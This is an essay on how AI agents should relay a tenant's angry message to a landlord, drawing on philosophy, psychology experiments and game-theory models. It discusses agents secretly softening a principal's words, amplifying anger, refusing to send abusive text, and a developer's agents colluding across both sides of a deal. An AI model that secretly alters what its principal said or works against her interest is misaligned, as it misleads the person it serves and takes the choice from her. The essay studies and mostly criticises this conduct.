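Experiments can't establish that an agent should serve the tenant's settled wishes, because that is a moral claim. John Stuart Mill gave it some support in *On Liberty* (1859) with the example of a man about to step onto an unsafe bridge. If there is no time to warn him, an officer may pull him back, because he doesn't want to fall into the river. If the bridge is only risky, the officer should warn him and let him choose, unless he is a child, delirious, or too agitated to think. The agent could say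 that the tenant is too agitated to think. But the man knows that the officer stopped him, while a tenant whose agent softens her anger without telling her may believe that it was passed on.

### Why her calm wishes may not settle it

The calm tenant can be mistaken too. Loewenstein finds that people give too little weight to both past and future visceral states. By Monday she may have forgotten how humiliating it was when the landlord accused her of wrecking the carpet. Some people stand up for themselves only when angry, and when they are calm they let a landlord keep 300 to avoid a scene. People may also be calm because they are tired or afraid.

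A better test of what she really wants is what she would stand by both when angry and when calm, knowing how the landlord is likely to react. If she still wants to call him a thief after a week and a frank talk about the risks, that is her settled wish.

An agent that softens someone's anger without asking is also guessing what that person wants. *Changing Places* (Van Boven, Loewenstein and colleagues, 2013) proposes that people predict how someone else will react to an emotional situation by first imagining their own reaction and then adjusting for differences between them. In one of its studies, 79 percent of the people who read about three hikers stranded without food mentioned putting themselves in the hikers' place. Since people tend to underestimate how much an emotion would change their own wishes, they also underestimate how much it changes other people's.

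These judges were human. A language model has no anger of its own to draw on, so it may avoid this error. But it still has to infer from a few lines of text what this tenant will want, and it may rely mostly on what other people would want.

Some invented numbers show how much depends on the guess. Suppose 70 percent of the people who dictate "he's a thief" will later regret sending it, and count each regretted insult as a loss of 100. Asking "Are you sure?" counts as a loss of 5, for the time and annoyance. Only half of those who would regret the insult remove it when asked, because they are still angry. The loss from secretly removing an insult that someone really wanted to send is harder to estimate, so the table includes two values for it.

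| What the agent does | Average loss if a secret, unwanted change counts as 100 | Average loss if it counts as 150 |
|---|---|---|
| Sends the insult as dictated | 70 | 70 |
| Removes it without saying so | 30 | 45 |
| Asks first | 40 | 40 |

Silent softening can therefore come out ahead, and its defenders are right that angry people don't always give the answer they later wish they had given. The result changes if a secret change costs more than about 133, or if at least two-thirds of those who would regret the insult act on the hint, as more might if the agent let the letter wait until morning. Secrecy also prevents the agent from finding out whether it is right about the 70 percent, because the people it overruled never learn of the change and so never complain.

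### What secrecy adds

A principal who isn't told about the change is also misled about her own conversation. Suppose the landlord reads a mild request and replies, "Thanks for your message, I'll look into it." That is an ordinary answer to the letter he received, but the tenant thinks he is answering an accusation of theft. She may conclude that he has no shame, or that insults work on him, and she will base her next message on this misunderstanding.

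She also can't correct a change she doesn't know about. If the agent tells her afterwards that it softened the letter, she knows what the landlord read and can write again. That is much better than not telling her, though she can't take back the courteous letter.

Secret softening may also stop working once people expect it. A tenant who suspects that the app tones everything down may dictate a harsher message to compensate. The agent would then have even more trouble telling what she wants.

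### Orders given in advance

In Homer's *Odyssey*, Odysseus wants to hear the Sirens, whose song lures sailors to their deaths. He has his crew tie him to the mast and orders them to tie him tighter if he begs for release. Loewenstein mentions a more ordinary method, putting the alarm clock across the bedroom.

Suppose that when the tenant set up the app, she wrote, "When I'm furious, tone it down, whatever I say at the time." If the agent then removes "thief", it is following one of her instructions over another, as she told it to. If she never wrote anything like that, the agent can only guess what she would have written.

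Loewenstein quotes Adam Smith's description of a man in the grip of passion who knows he is breaking rules that "in all his cool hours, he had resolved never to infringe". A tenant who has never thought about how she wants to behave in a quarrel has made no such resolution, so the agent would be inventing one for her.

People write advance orders when they are calm, so they may not foresee how they will feel when they are angry. The tenant may have been thinking of a rude email from a delivery company, not of a landlord who kept her savings and blamed her for it. Some psychiatric patients sign "Ulysses contracts", which ask doctors to treat them in a later crisis even if they object at the time. Many have been through such a crisis before and know what they are agreeing to. Similarly, a tenant who has regretted three angry letters is in a better position to restrain herself in advance than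 one who has never sent any.

The order should therefore specify which disputes it covers and whether she can cancel it while angry. It should also specify whether the agent may keep its edits from her, since permission to soften a letter isn't permission to hide the change. Odysseus knew he was tied up. A tenant could agree not to hear about an edit until the next morning, but only if she made that choice knowingly.

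### Nussbaum on payback

People who argue for softening anger treat it as a disturbance that will pass. Philosophers disagree about whether anger also has value. In *Anger and Forgiveness*, Nussbaum (2016) argues that anger has two parts, the belief that someone has done a serious wrong and the belief that it would be good if the wrongdoer suffered for it.

Nussbaum objects to the second part. If the tenant thinks that ruining the landlord would make up for her loss, she is mistaken, because his ruin wouldn't return her 1,200. In her earlier article *Transitional Anger* (2015), Nussbaum calls this kind of belief "futile magical thinking". If the tenant instead wants to humble him because he made her feel small, ruining him might work. In that case, Nussbaum objects that the tenant cares too much about who ranks above whom.

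Neither criticism applies to what Nussbaum calls Transition-Anger, whose whole content is "How outrageous. Something should be done about that." It focuses on what would help in the future, but Nussbaum thinks it rarely occurs without some wish for payback. Ordinary anger can still be useful as a signal that something is wrong, a motive for dealing with it, and a deterrent.

Nussbaum also says that in dealings with people who are neither intimates nor public officials, which would include most landlords, people should learn to see how petty the slights are and leave serious wrongs to the law. In the deposit dispute, following this advice would mean keeping the demand for 1,200 and the court claim, and cutting "I'll ruin him online". An honest review could stay if its purpose was to warn other renters. "Thief" would probably go, because it mainly serves to humiliate the landlord.

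Nussbaum's argument therefore favors the softened letter, but it gives much less support to softening it in secret. A reasonable person moves past anger by noticing that payback is pointless. If the agent edits the tenant's letter without telling her, she remains as vengeful as before. Nussbaum's model is the end of Aeschylus's *Oresteia*, in which the goddess Athena persuades the Furies, who hunt down wrongdoers, to give up revenge and join the city. On Nussbaum's reading, caging the Furies would not have been enough, and secretly filtering the tenant's messages is much more like caging them than persuading them.

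### Srinivasan on apt anger

Srinivasan (2018) argues in *The Aptness of Anger* that anger need not include a wish for revenge. Someone betrayed by a friend may want the friend to recognise the pain the betrayal caused. That recognition might hurt the friend, but an unrelated injury, such as a broken leg, would not give the betrayed person what she wants.

Srinivasan considers anger apt when a real moral violation has occurred, the angry person knows about it and is angry because of that knowledge, and the anger is in proportion to the violation. Anger can be apt whether or not it does any good. An unfaithful partner who says "don't get angry, it will only make me cheat more" may be right, but saying so wrongs the other person again.

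Srinivasan thinks apt anger has value even when it achieves nothing, because feeling it is a way of appreciating an injustice as well as knowing about it. Someone who believed all the right things and always acted well, but felt nothing about cruelty, would be missing something. By expressing anger, people also mark the wrong publicly and call on others to see it.

So a wronged person may have to choose between being aptly angry and improving her situation. Srinivasan calls having to make this choice *affective injustice*, a further injustice on top of the original one. Hildebrand and Jackson's *Reframing Affective Injustice* treats this dilemma as central to the problem Srinivasan identified. People who tell the victim not to get angry "because it only makes things worse" may be right about the consequences. But they treat the wrong as a practical problem for her to manage and take for granted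 the unfair way others respond to her anger.

In *The Aptness of Anger*, an interview about the essay (Srinivasan and Law, 2026), Srinivasan gives the example of a foreign student in the United States whose well-meaning friend warns her not to show anger about Gaza in case the government deports her. Srinivasan says the advice may be kind and sensible, but it is also part of the injustice the student faces.

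A withheld deposit is a much smaller matter, and Srinivasan is mainly concerned with victims of systematic oppression. The argument applies most clearly if the landlord routinely keeps the deposits of, say, foreign tenants and dismisses their complaints as hysteria. But it has some force in any dispute where one person has wronged another.

Whether the tenant's anger is apt depends on facts the agent may not have. If the landlord knows he has no right to the money, her anger is apt and "thief" is roughly accurate. If he sincerely believes she ruined the carpet but didn't bother to send a list of damage, her anger about the missing list can be apt, but the accusation of theft is false. If she did ruin the carpet but has good reason to think she didn't, Srinivasan would excuse her anger without calling it apt. "I'll ruin him" looks out of proportion in all three cases.

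An agent might make the choice between anger and self-interest easier. The tenant can be as angry as she likes with the app while it writes the landlord a letter that won't hurt her claim. She is spared the effort of sounding calm, which is part of what makes the choice hard. But this helps her only if she has chosen it. An agent that does it unasked decides for her that she must appear calm and hides that decision from her. It also keeps her from communicating her anger to the landlord.

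### A grievance without an insult

Srinivasan's argument is a good reason to tell the landlord what he did and that the tenant is angry about it, but a weaker reason to send him insults. Srinivasan says that when violence is wrong, it is presumably wrong in itself and not because of its consequences. So showing that someone's anger is apt doesn't show that acting on it violently is permissible.

Insults are far less serious than violence, so the comparison is limited. Srinivasan also defends stinging words, and counts the rhetoric of James Baldwin and Malcolm X as part of their anger. But a sentence can sting because it is true. "You have kept 1,200 of my client's money for six weeks, and you have not named one thing she damaged" is harsher than most insults, but unlike "scum", it tells the landlord what he did, and he can check every word.

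Some philosophers reject the defence of apt anger. Paytas (2022), in *Aptness Isn't Enough*, grants that people have reason to appraise wrongdoing accurately, but argues that they should give up anger anyway. The tenant's agent can often avoid taking sides. Nussbaum could accept the sentence about the six weeks as a signal that something has gone wrong, and Srinivasan would want the landlord to read it. They would disagree more about an agent that deleted the sentence to keep the letter pleasant. Nussbaum might object that the letter had lost useful information, while Srinivasan might object that it failed to register the wrong at all.

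### Whose anger people punish

The same angry words can hurt one person more than another. In *Can an Angry Woman Get Ahead?*, Brescoll and Uhlmann (2008) showed people videos of a job applicant who described losing an important account and said it had made them either angry or sad. Viewers thought an angry man deserved a salary of almost $38,000 on average, and an angry woman about $23,500. Women judged the angry woman as harshly as men did, and anger counted against a female chief executive as well as a female trainee.

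Viewers tended to explain the man's anger by what had happened to him and the woman's by her character. Srinivasan describes the same habit among bigots, who treat a woman's anger as a sign that she is shrill and so never ask whether she has a reason for it. When Brescoll and Uhlmann's applicants gave an outside cause for their anger, the difference between men and women disappeared.

Later experiments found similar penalties in writing, where readers knew little about the writer beyond a name. In *One Angry Woman* (Salerno and Peter-Hagene, 2015), students discussed a murder case by computer with what they thought were five other jurors, one of whom always disagreed with the rest. When that juror made angry comments under a man's name, the students became less sure of their own verdict, but when the same comments appeared under a woman's name, they became surer of it.

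In 2019, Salerno, Peter-Hagene and Jay reported that anger also made African Americans less influential in such discussions. Results for Black women are less clear. Marshburn and colleagues (2020) concluded that expressing anger at work disadvantages women regardless of race, while Motro and colleagues (2022) found that observers were especially likely to blame a Black woman's anger on her personality. All these experiments measured status, influence or job evaluations among people with nothing at stake, so we can't use them to predict how much a landlord would pay.

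An agent could use these findings to protect people. If the landlord would take an angry letter seriously from a man but dismiss the same letter from this tenant, a calm letter saves her from a penalty she doesn't deserve. Her agent is also better placed than she is to keep the landlord's prejudice from hurting her claim.

But an agent that softened women's anger more than men's would add to the problem. Landlords would receive men's complaints at full strength and women's as polite inquiries, which could confirm the belief that women don't mind very much. Nobody would have to confront the prejudice, because the agent would have removed the anger that provoked it. If the agent did this without asking, the tenant wouldn't know it had treated her differently because she is a woman.

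An agent might also misjudge who is angry. Sap and colleagues (2019) found in *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* that automated classifiers were up to twice as likely to label tweets by African Americans offensive as tweets by others. Those models are old, but an agent with a similar bias would soften some people's ordinary speech while leaving other people's insults unchanged.

The experiment with outside causes suggests it is safer to give the reason for the anger in everyone's letters. "She is angry because you sent no list of damage" makes it harder to conclude that she is just an angry person. The agent also doesn't have to guess how prejudiced the landlord is. If the tenant thinks a calmer letter would work better with this landlord, she can ask for one.

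### What the landlord is owed

The landlord never agreed to take abuse. The tenant chose the app and can stop using it, but he simply receives whatever it sends.

That doesn't give him a right to receive only pleasant messages. If he kept money that isn't his, he can't complain when its owner angrily tells him so. He may be worse off if the agent hides an accusation from him, because he loses the chance to answer it. He can reasonably object to abuse that has no bearing on the dispute, such as mockery of his accent, threats against his family, or hourly messages through the night. An assistant who opens his mail has a stronger complaint, because she didn't keep the deposit.

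He can also have his own agent filter out the insults. Then he is choosing what he reads, and nobody has altered what the tenant said. She hasn't given her own agent permission to alter it.

Suppose she has read the softened draft, put "thief" back, and forbidden any more changes. The agent can warn her again or send the letter as written. If the wording is abusive enough, it can refuse to send it, even though she is entitled to the money and wants to use those words. The landlord's interests can justify that refusal, because an agent isn't obliged to mistreat a third person for its principal. They don't justify pretending to obey her while secretly editing the letter, because an open refusal keeps the abuse out of the agent's message just as well.

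The best argument for secretly softening a tenant's message is that if the agent refuses to convey her anger, she may write something worse herself. That will sometimes happen, but the message will then be her own, and most people still feel some reluctance when they have to type the words themselves.

Secret softening can also harm the person it is meant to protect. If the tenant dictates, "Tell him I'm coming round tonight to smash his windows," and the agent sends a polite request for prompt payment, the landlord won't know that he may be in danger.

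## What changes when both sides bargain through AI agents?

If the landlord also has an agent, the tenant's words may pass through her agent and then his before he sees them, if he sees them at all. A habit that does little harm in one agent, such as making every complaint slightly sharper, can do much more harm once most agents share it. Hardly any experiments have tested this directly, so the models below use invented numbers. They illustrate how each effect would work but don't predict its size.

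### When every agent uses the same tone

Suppose 30 percent of the people in a negotiation have reached their limit and will walk away if pushed further. Of these, 80 percent show anger, compared with 20 percent of everyone else. Out of 100 people, 24 show anger and are at their limit, while 14 show anger but still have room to give. Someone who sees the other person show anger can therefore infer a 63 percent chance (24 out of 38) that the other person is at their limit.

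If everyone's agent amplifies anger, 90 percent of the people at their limit might sound angry, along with 70 percent of the rest. Then 27 of the people who sound angry are at their limit, and 49 could give more. If agents instead dampen anger until nobody sounds angry, nobody can tell from tone who is at their limit.

| What all agents do | People at their limit who sound angry | Others who sound angry | Chance that an angry-sounding person is at their limit |
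|---|---|---|---|
| Relay | 80% | 20% | 63% |
| Amplify | 90% | 70% | 36% |
| Dampen | 0% | 0% | Nobody sounds angry, so the estimate stays at 30% for everyone |

People who really are at their limit lose the most. Their counterparts can no longer tell them from people who aren't, so they push them too far and lose deals that both sides wanted.

When agents make mildly annoyed people and furious people sound alike, as the models that Kwon and colleagues tested may tend to do, the other side can't tell how angry someone is. Exaggeration alone doesn't cause this problem, because if every agent made its principal sound exactly a fifth angrier, people could learn to correct for it.

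The first people to use an amplifying agent could still gain from it. A landlord who hasn't noticed the change will still think a tenant who sends an angry letter has a 63 percent chance of being at her limit. Once he notices, the advantage disappears, and people who write their own angry letters lose credibility too.

Stating the anger in plain words can preserve the information, but agents can exaggerate in words as easily as in tone. If every agent claims that its client is furious and about to file, the landlord will ignore those claims too. The claims help only if he can check them or if agents have something to lose by lying.

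### Anger as a commitment

Anger may also reveal what someone would do against their own interest. The economist Robert Frank argued in *Passions Within Reason* (1988) that emotions work as commitments. Collins (2012), in *Robert Frank’s Passions Within Reason*, explains that anger makes people punish a cheat even when they would be better off letting the cheat go.

Suppose the landlord keeps only 100 of the deposit, and the tenant has an even chance of winning it back at a cost of 60. Suing is worth 0.5 × 100 − 60 = −10 to her, so she will drop the matter if she is calm. If the landlord believes she is angry enough to sue anyway, he should pay, because a hearing would cost him 140 on average.

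For anger to make a threat believable, as *Predictably Angry* notes, other people must be able to tell in advance who will get angry, and angry people must actually be inclined to do damage. *The Commitment Function of Angry Facial Expressions* reports an ultimatum game experiment in which people read a written threat to reject any offer below a certain share, then watched a clip of an angry or neutral face while deciding how much to offer. The angry face raised offers when the threat demanded 70 percent of the money, but made no difference when it demanded an even split, which people already found believable. Anger therefore seems to help most when the threat is otherwise doubtful.

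An AI agent can effortlessly write a furious letter for anyone, so the letter is poor evidence that its principal would sue at a loss. Frank's theory is also disputed. *Emotions as strategic signals* rejects the game theory behind it and examines how much of the rest still holds.

In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), the economist Thomas Schelling described a way to commit to a position that doesn't need emotion, which is to bargain through an agent whose instructions are visibly hard to change. The agent may also have its own reasons to be stubborn. An insurance company, for example, can threaten to go to court more credibly than a driver can, because it has a reputation to protect in later cases.

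The tenant could instruct her agent to file a claim automatically on Monday unless 1,000 has arrived, and show the landlord the instruction. He would then not need to judge how angry she is, but he would have to believe that she couldn't cancel the instruction before Monday. *Credible Threats* (2025) criticises work in Schelling's tradition for taking this ability to commit for granted, and instead explains credible threats by anger and frustration.

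Committing is also dangerous when both sides can do it. If her agent is locked into accepting no less than 1,000 and his into paying no more than 950, they will go to court, although both could have gained by settling.

### How anger could build up

The British scientist Lewis Fry Richardson described arms races with a pair of equations, one for each country. Each country arms faster when its rival has more weapons and more slowly when its own weapons are a burden. A constant in each equation represents that country's underlying grievances. The race speeds up or settles down depending on how strongly the two countries react to each other.

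In a simpler model of two angry people bargaining through agents, each person responds with 0.9 times the anger shown to them, and each agent multiplies its principal's anger by a fixed number. The tenant starts at 40 on a scale from 0 to 100. If both agents relay anger unchanged, multiplying it by 1, the landlord sees 40 and responds with 36, and the tenant then responds with 32.4. A full round therefore multiplies the tenant's anger by 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81.

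| Her agent multiplies by | His agent multiplies by | A full round multiplies anger by | Her anger after five rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.81 | 14 |
| 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.17 | 86 |
| 1.2 | 0.7 | 0.68 | 6 |

AI agents can make a quarrel between two people keep escalating when it would otherwise have died down. If both agents amplify anger equally, this happens once each adds more than about 11 percent. One dampening agent can be enough to prevent it.

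This version leaves out Richardson's constant for grievances, but the tenant still has a grievance because she hasn't got her deposit back. Suppose that each person also feels 2 points of fresh anger every time they respond, whatever the message says. With faithful agents, their anger then settles at 20 instead of fading to zero. If each agent amplifies anger by 5 percent, it settles at about 36. If each passes on only 70 percent of the anger, it settles at about 5. Only removing the grievance would bring it to zero.

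The model's most important assumption is that the principals read the messages. If the landlord's agent tells him only that the tenant wants 1,200 by Friday, he sees no anger to respond to. Whether the spiral continues between the agents then depends on how they react to hostility.

The model also assumes that everyone reacts to the other side's anger in the same fixed proportion, but some sellers in the jersey dispute stayed calm and their buyers became less angry. The correlation between the two sides' anger on eBay can't be used to estimate this proportion, because it measures how closely their anger was linked, not how strongly people reacted. The model also leaves out the possibility that someone makes a good offer, walks away, or takes a message less seriously because they know the app exaggerates.

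### Do agents escalate with each other?

The largest study of hostility between AI agents is *MoltNet* (2026), which covers 148,000 agents over the first month of Moltbook, a discussion site for agents that opened in January 2026. A language model labelled each post and comment as hostile if it was openly antagonistic towards another agent.

Agents were less hostile in their comments than people on Reddit. Most hostile comments got no reply, and most of the replies they did get were neutral. But hostility also spread. When the original post was hostile, 13.7 percent of the comments were too, compared with 3.6 percent otherwise. When the first comment was hostile, 25.9 percent of later comments were too, compared with 11.1 percent otherwise.

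These are correlations, and some topics probably attract both hostile posts and hostile comments. People were also behind some of the agents' posts. More importantly, agents on Moltbook had nothing to settle, so they lost nothing by ignoring an insult. If the landlord's agent ignores the tenant's agent, there is no quarrel, but the tenant doesn't get her money.

Two agents in a dispute can also start angrily and calm down. In the sample jersey dispute from Kwon and colleagues, Claude played both sides. The first two messages scored 0.93 and 0.98 for anger. The scores fell to 0.30 and 0.15 when the agents proposed removing both reviews, and rose above 0.8 again when they returned to discussing the apology. The buyer accepted a deal in its last message, which scored 0.10. The agents' anger seems to have followed the subject under discussion as much as the other side's tone, rather than simply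 escalating. But this is one example, and the classifier that scored it mistakes some calm complaints for anger.

An agent that dampens anger may have little effect on one instructed to stay angry, as Luca and colleagues' buyers were, but it could still keep its own principal from getting angrier.

The same model ran both agents in each of these disputes and sales, and in each negotiation in Vaccaro and colleagues' competition. Agents from different developers might misread each other more often.

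### Why each side might want an angrier agent

Even if both sides would be better off with calm agents, each may be tempted to use an angry one. In the original deposit case, the tenant and landlord together save 150 by staying out of court. Suppose two calm agents always settle and split this evenly. If only one agent amplifies anger, 10 percent of the talks fail, but in the rest its principal gets 110 and the other side gets 40. If both amplify anger, neither side intimidates the other, so they still split the 150 evenly when they settle, but 40 percent of the talks fail.

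| Tenant's agent | Landlord's agent | Chance of settling | Her average gain | His average gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calm | Calm | 100% | 75 | 75 |
| Amplifies | Calm | 90% | 99 | 36 |
| Calm | Amplifies | 90% | 36 | 99 |
| Amplifies | Amplifies | 60% | 45 | 45 |
| Amplifies | Amplifies (variant) | 20% | 15 | 15 |

If we set aside the last row for now, the tenant gains more by amplifying whether the landlord's agent is calm (99 against 75) or amplifies (45 against 36). The landlord can reason in the same way, so both amplify and get 45 each, when they could have had 75 each if both agents had stayed calm. Game theorists call this a *prisoner's dilemma*.

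In the variant, two amplifying agents fail to settle 80 percent of the time, which is the worst result for both principals. If the tenant expects his agent to amplify, she should now stay calm, because she gets 36 that way and only 15 if her agent amplifies too. This is the game of *chicken*, named after drivers who race towards each other to see who swerves first. Each side wants to convince the other that it won't back down, and could do so by giving its agent a visible, unchangeable order to stay furious. If both sides give such an order, they usually fail to settle. With these numbers, the dilemma turns into chicken when two amplifying agents settle less than 48 percent of the time.

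It's also possible that amplifying anger earns less than staying calm, even against a calm agent. If talks failed 40 percent of the time when only one side amplified, the amplifier would gain 0.6 × 110 = 66 on average, less than the 75 from staying calm. Each side would then prefer to stay calm if it trusted the other to do the same. The evidence from disputes makes this quite plausible, and warm agents earned more overall than cold ones in Vaccaro's competition. But people choose agents by what they think works, so a tenant who believes anger gets better deals may still ask an agent to amplify it.

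### Lawyers known for cooperating

Opposing lawyers face a similar problem when their clients don't trust each other. *Disputing Through Agents* (Gilson and Mnookin, 1994) describes a lawsuit over $100 in which each side holds some evidence that helps it and some that hurts it. If both disclose everything, each gets $50. If both hide what they can, each spends $15 digging for the other's evidence and ends up with $35. If only one side hides evidence, it gets $70 and the other gets $15. Each side gets more by hiding evidence, whatever the other does, just as each did by amplifying in the first version of the deposit game.

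The clients could sign a contract promising to cooperate, but a judge would struggle to tell whether someone had broken it. The clients will probably never sue each other again, so neither has a reputation to protect, but their lawyers do because they meet the same opponents for years. A client who intends to cooperate can therefore show it by hiring a lawyer who would lose a valuable reputation if they used unfair tactics.

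Gilson and Mnookin set out when clients can cooperate through their choice of lawyers. Some lawyers must be known for cooperating, and clients must reveal whom they have hired before the lawsuit starts. A client who picked a cooperative lawyer must then be able to switch for free if the other side picked a "gladiator", but neither side can be allowed to switch once the case is under way. Under these conditions, a client loses nothing by trying a cooperative lawyer first.

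The reputation also has to be worth more to the lawyer than anything a client would pay for a betrayal. Opposing lawyers must be able to notice bad behaviour and tell others, which is easier in a small legal community. Gilson and Mnookin found some support for this, which they acknowledge is anecdotal, in conversations with Californian divorce lawyers, including detailed interviews with five in the north of the state. These lawyers knew who was cooperative and who wasn't, and the cooperative ones exchanged documents informally. One turned away any client "hell bent upon hiring an advocate to disembowel the adverse party". Divorce practice in the larger legal community of Los Angeles was apparently more hostile.

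Misunderstandings are a particular threat because a single one can set off repeated retaliation by both sides. Many lawyers say they cooperate until the other side stops and then retaliate, a strategy known as *tit-for-tat*. It won a famous computer tournament, but finished eighth out of 13 in a similar one where players sometimes misread each other's moves. A more forgiving strategy won that tournament. An agent that mistakes a firm complaint for an insult and answers in kind could start the same cycle.

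Croson and Mnookin (1997), in *Does Disputing Through Agents Enhance Cooperation?*, tested the idea with 86 Harvard law students. Each chose an agent to play ten rounds of a prisoner's dilemma for money. One agent always cooperated, another never did, and a third followed any mixture the student specified. Two cooperative agents earned their principals $5 each, and two uncooperative ones earned them $3 each. When an uncooperative agent met a cooperative one, its principal earned $7 and the other principal earned $1.

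When the choice was final, 17.5 percent of students picked the cooperative agent. When students could replace a cooperative agent if it faced an uncooperative or mixed one, 76.1 percent picked the cooperative agent at first. All nine students who had to decide whether to replace their agent replaced it.

The experiment applies rather well to software agents because its "lawyers" were fixed rules that always did what they were supposed to. But it also guaranteed the conditions that are hardest to meet in practice. It shows that people will choose a cooperative agent if they can trust the other side's reputation and protect themselves, but not how anyone would build such a reputation.

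### Could AI agents build such a reputation?

An AI model could earn a reputation faster than a lawyer can, since it takes part in far more disputes and outsiders can test it. Models already differ in ways that matter to a counterpart, such as how often they walked away in Kwon's simulated jersey disputes. The few leading developers are also easier to keep track of than thousands of lawyers.

But a model's instructions can change its behaviour completely, so the landlord would need reliable evidence both that the tenant's agent runs on a certain model and that its instructions don't override the model's usual restraint. The model's reputation may also no longer be accurate after an update.

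AI agents are easier to replace than lawyers. A client who fires a lawyer in the middle of a case has to pay another one to learn the facts, but a new agent can read the file almost instantly. A tenant therefore risks little by starting with a cooperative agent, because she can replace it in seconds if the landlord uses an aggressive one. But she can also replace it halfway through, after the landlord's agent has been open about the carpet. For a cooperative agent to be a real commitment, the app might have to warn the other side when a principal replaces the agent or changes its instructions.

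Gilson and Mnookin describe a lawyer who did something similar. When a client told him to stop cooperating, he said "en garde" to the opposing lawyer, who then knew not to rely on his usual openness. This protected the lawyer's reputation but may have breached his duty to keep the client's plans confidential. Gilson and Mnookin would prefer clients to agree in advance that a cooperative lawyer may withdraw if lawyer and client later disagree about tactics. The tenant could accept a similar term when she chooses her agent. Accepting it would limit her later choices, but it would make her promise to cooperate believable.

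A large developer can also resist pressure from a single angry user, just as a big law firm can survive losing one client, but it is less able to resist millions of users who think a rival's agent bargains harder.

### One developer on both sides

If the same company supplies both agents, it can solve the prisoner's dilemma without relying on reputation. It can train both to stay calm, so that each side gains 75 instead of 45, and it could do this for all its users at once.

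But the tenant's agent would then be following a policy designed partly to benefit the landlord. *AI Agents and the Law* (2025) argues that if a developer's idea of harmlessness deprives a principal of a benefit, the agent falls short of the loyalty a human agent would owe. A principal who could have gained 99 by amplifying anger against a calm opponent might make that complaint.

The policy can reasonably be defended if she chose it knowingly. Before a dispute starts, she can't count on being the only one with an aggressive agent, so a rule that calms both sides may be her best option. Choosing it resembles hiring a cooperative lawyer. The policy is much harder to defend if the company never told her about it, or if it favours one side. A landlord who already holds the deposit can wait through a long, courteous exchange in which nothing happens, while the tenant can't. A calming policy would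 therefore need to let her agent state her grievance, set a deadline and file a claim.

Kolt warns that a buyer's agent and a seller's agent could collude if the same company develops and operates both. Kolt also thinks that getting informed consent from every principal of a popular system would be impractical, and that agents should promote a wider range of interests than "single-minded loyalty" allows. But asking each user to approve one general rule about tone is much easier than asking them to approve every decision, so having many users doesn't excuse a company from asking.

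Collusion between agents could also make disputes worse. Gilson and Mnookin warn that two lawyers who charge by the hour both earn more if their clients keep fighting. A company that ran both agents in the deposit dispute and charged for each message would have the same incentive to prolong it.

A company that runs both agents may know both sides' limits, 900 and 1,050. With both principals' permission, it could propose 975 immediately and spare them the argument. Without safeguards, it could just as easily steer them towards 910. Desai and Riedl expect that companies offering agents will have to show that they have no conflicts of interest. That may be difficult here, since the landlord may have 300 flats and a subscription, while the tenant may use the app only once.

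## How could an agent handle an angry instruction?

Whatever agent the landlord uses, the tenant's agent still has to respond to her instruction, "Tell him he's a thief, I want all of it by Friday or I'll ruin him online." It can find out most of what she means with a question or two and then show her a draft. Suppose her fallback is again worth 900 and the landlord would pay up to 1,050 to stay out of court. She moved out six weeks ago. He has accused her of wrecking the carpet but has sent no photographs or list of damage.

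### Finding out what she wants

The agent first separates the demand for 1,200, the Friday deadline, the accusation, the threat and the furious tone. Asking about all five would be tedious for someone already angry, and the demand is clear enough. But the agent can't tell whether the Friday deadline matters, or whether she used "thief" to get the money or because she wants him to hear it.

The agent could therefore ask, "What matters most to you: the money, getting it this week, or what he said about the carpet?" Suppose she answers that she wants the money, that he should take back the carpet story, and that Friday was just the first date she thought of. The agent now knows it can trade a later payment for a larger one. It also asks whether she would file a court claim on Monday if he refuses, because it shouldn't announce a claim in the letter that she doesn't intend to file.

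Next, the agent gives its view of the likely effect. Calling the landlord a thief will probably bring an insult in return, while a complaint about missing photographs gives him something he can fix. The agent should say that this is only a forecast, based largely on evidence from students and online sales. TalkingParents, a messaging service for separated parents, offers a simpler kind of forecast with a scanner that rates a draft as positive, neutral or negative and flags wording that may feel blaming or hostile. Only the author sees the result. The rating doesn't predict whether the tenant will get her money, and a negative rating may be appropriate for a letter about a withheld deposit.

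If the tenant is too angry to consider any of this, the agent can offer to wait until morning. Iowa State University's *Say It Better*, a prototype for young separated parents, has users write an angry version they know they won't send. It then suggests a calmer version, or a more direct one that still isn't hostile. Waiting overnight does the tenant little harm when her deadline is Friday. If the landlord has made an offer that expires at midnight, the agent can ask him for more time and still hold back the angry letter.

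### Four versions of the letter

The agent could now draft any of these.

| Version | What the landlord would read |
|---|---|
| Relayed | "My client says you are a thief. She wants the whole 1,200 by Friday, and she will ruin you online if she doesn't get it." |
| Amplified | "You are a thief and a liar who robs every tenant you have. Pay 1,200 by Friday or my client will go to the police, the newspapers and everyone who rents from you." |
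| Softened | "My client asks you to return her deposit of 1,200 by Friday. If you do not, she will file a small-claims case on Monday." |
| Anger named | "My client is angry. You have kept her 1,200 for six weeks and blamed her for the carpet without sending a single photograph. Please return the money by Friday or send her your evidence. If you do neither, she will file a small-claims case on Monday." |

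The relayed letter conveys her anger to the landlord in nearly her own words. It also contains an insult he can answer and a threat he can show his lawyer, and it omits the court case, which would cost him 1,050 on average.

The amplified letter might frighten a landlord who has a lot to lose from publicity. But the claim about other tenants may be false, and the tenant never agreed to go to the police or the newspapers. If she does neither, the landlord has less reason to believe her next letter. When a principal asks for a stronger letter, the agent should first suggest adding facts or setting an earlier filing date.

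The softened letter keeps the full demand, and the tenant could show it to a judge without embarrassment. However, her landlord may take it for a routine request, and he could pay and keep telling people that she wrecked the carpet. *Personality engineering with AI agents* (2026) argues that few people can sustain very high warmth together with very high dominance, but that AI agents can, even when the other side is hostile. The paper is about research methods rather than disputes, but it suggests that the tenant's agent could answer abuse politely and still ask for 1,200.

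Naming the anger tells him what the grievance is and gives him two ways to respond. It may also help him see what she cares about. *Personalized Affective Perception via Continual Learning in Human-Agent Negotiation* (2026) cites research in which people inferred an AI's hidden preferences from its emotional reactions before bargaining, which helped them find joint gains. He may still hear an attack, or he may send a photograph that weakens her case. It is also unknown whether this letter would get deposits back more often than the softened one.

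Because the tenant cares about the carpet story, the agent should probably recommend the version in which she says she is angry. It should also tell her that it removed "thief" and replaced the online threat with a court claim.

### Sending it and reporting back

The agent should send only the text its principal approved. OurFamilyWizard's *ToneMeter AI* works similarly, because accepting a suggestion changes only the draft, which the parent can still edit or discard. The other parent gets a general notice that the writer may be using AI, but doesn't learn which messages it helped with.

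Suppose the landlord replies, "She's a liar and a slob. 950, and I never want to hear from her again." The agent should promptly report the offer of 950, say that he is angry and still blames her, and offer to show her his exact words. She needs to know about his anger because it may affect whether he will go higher.

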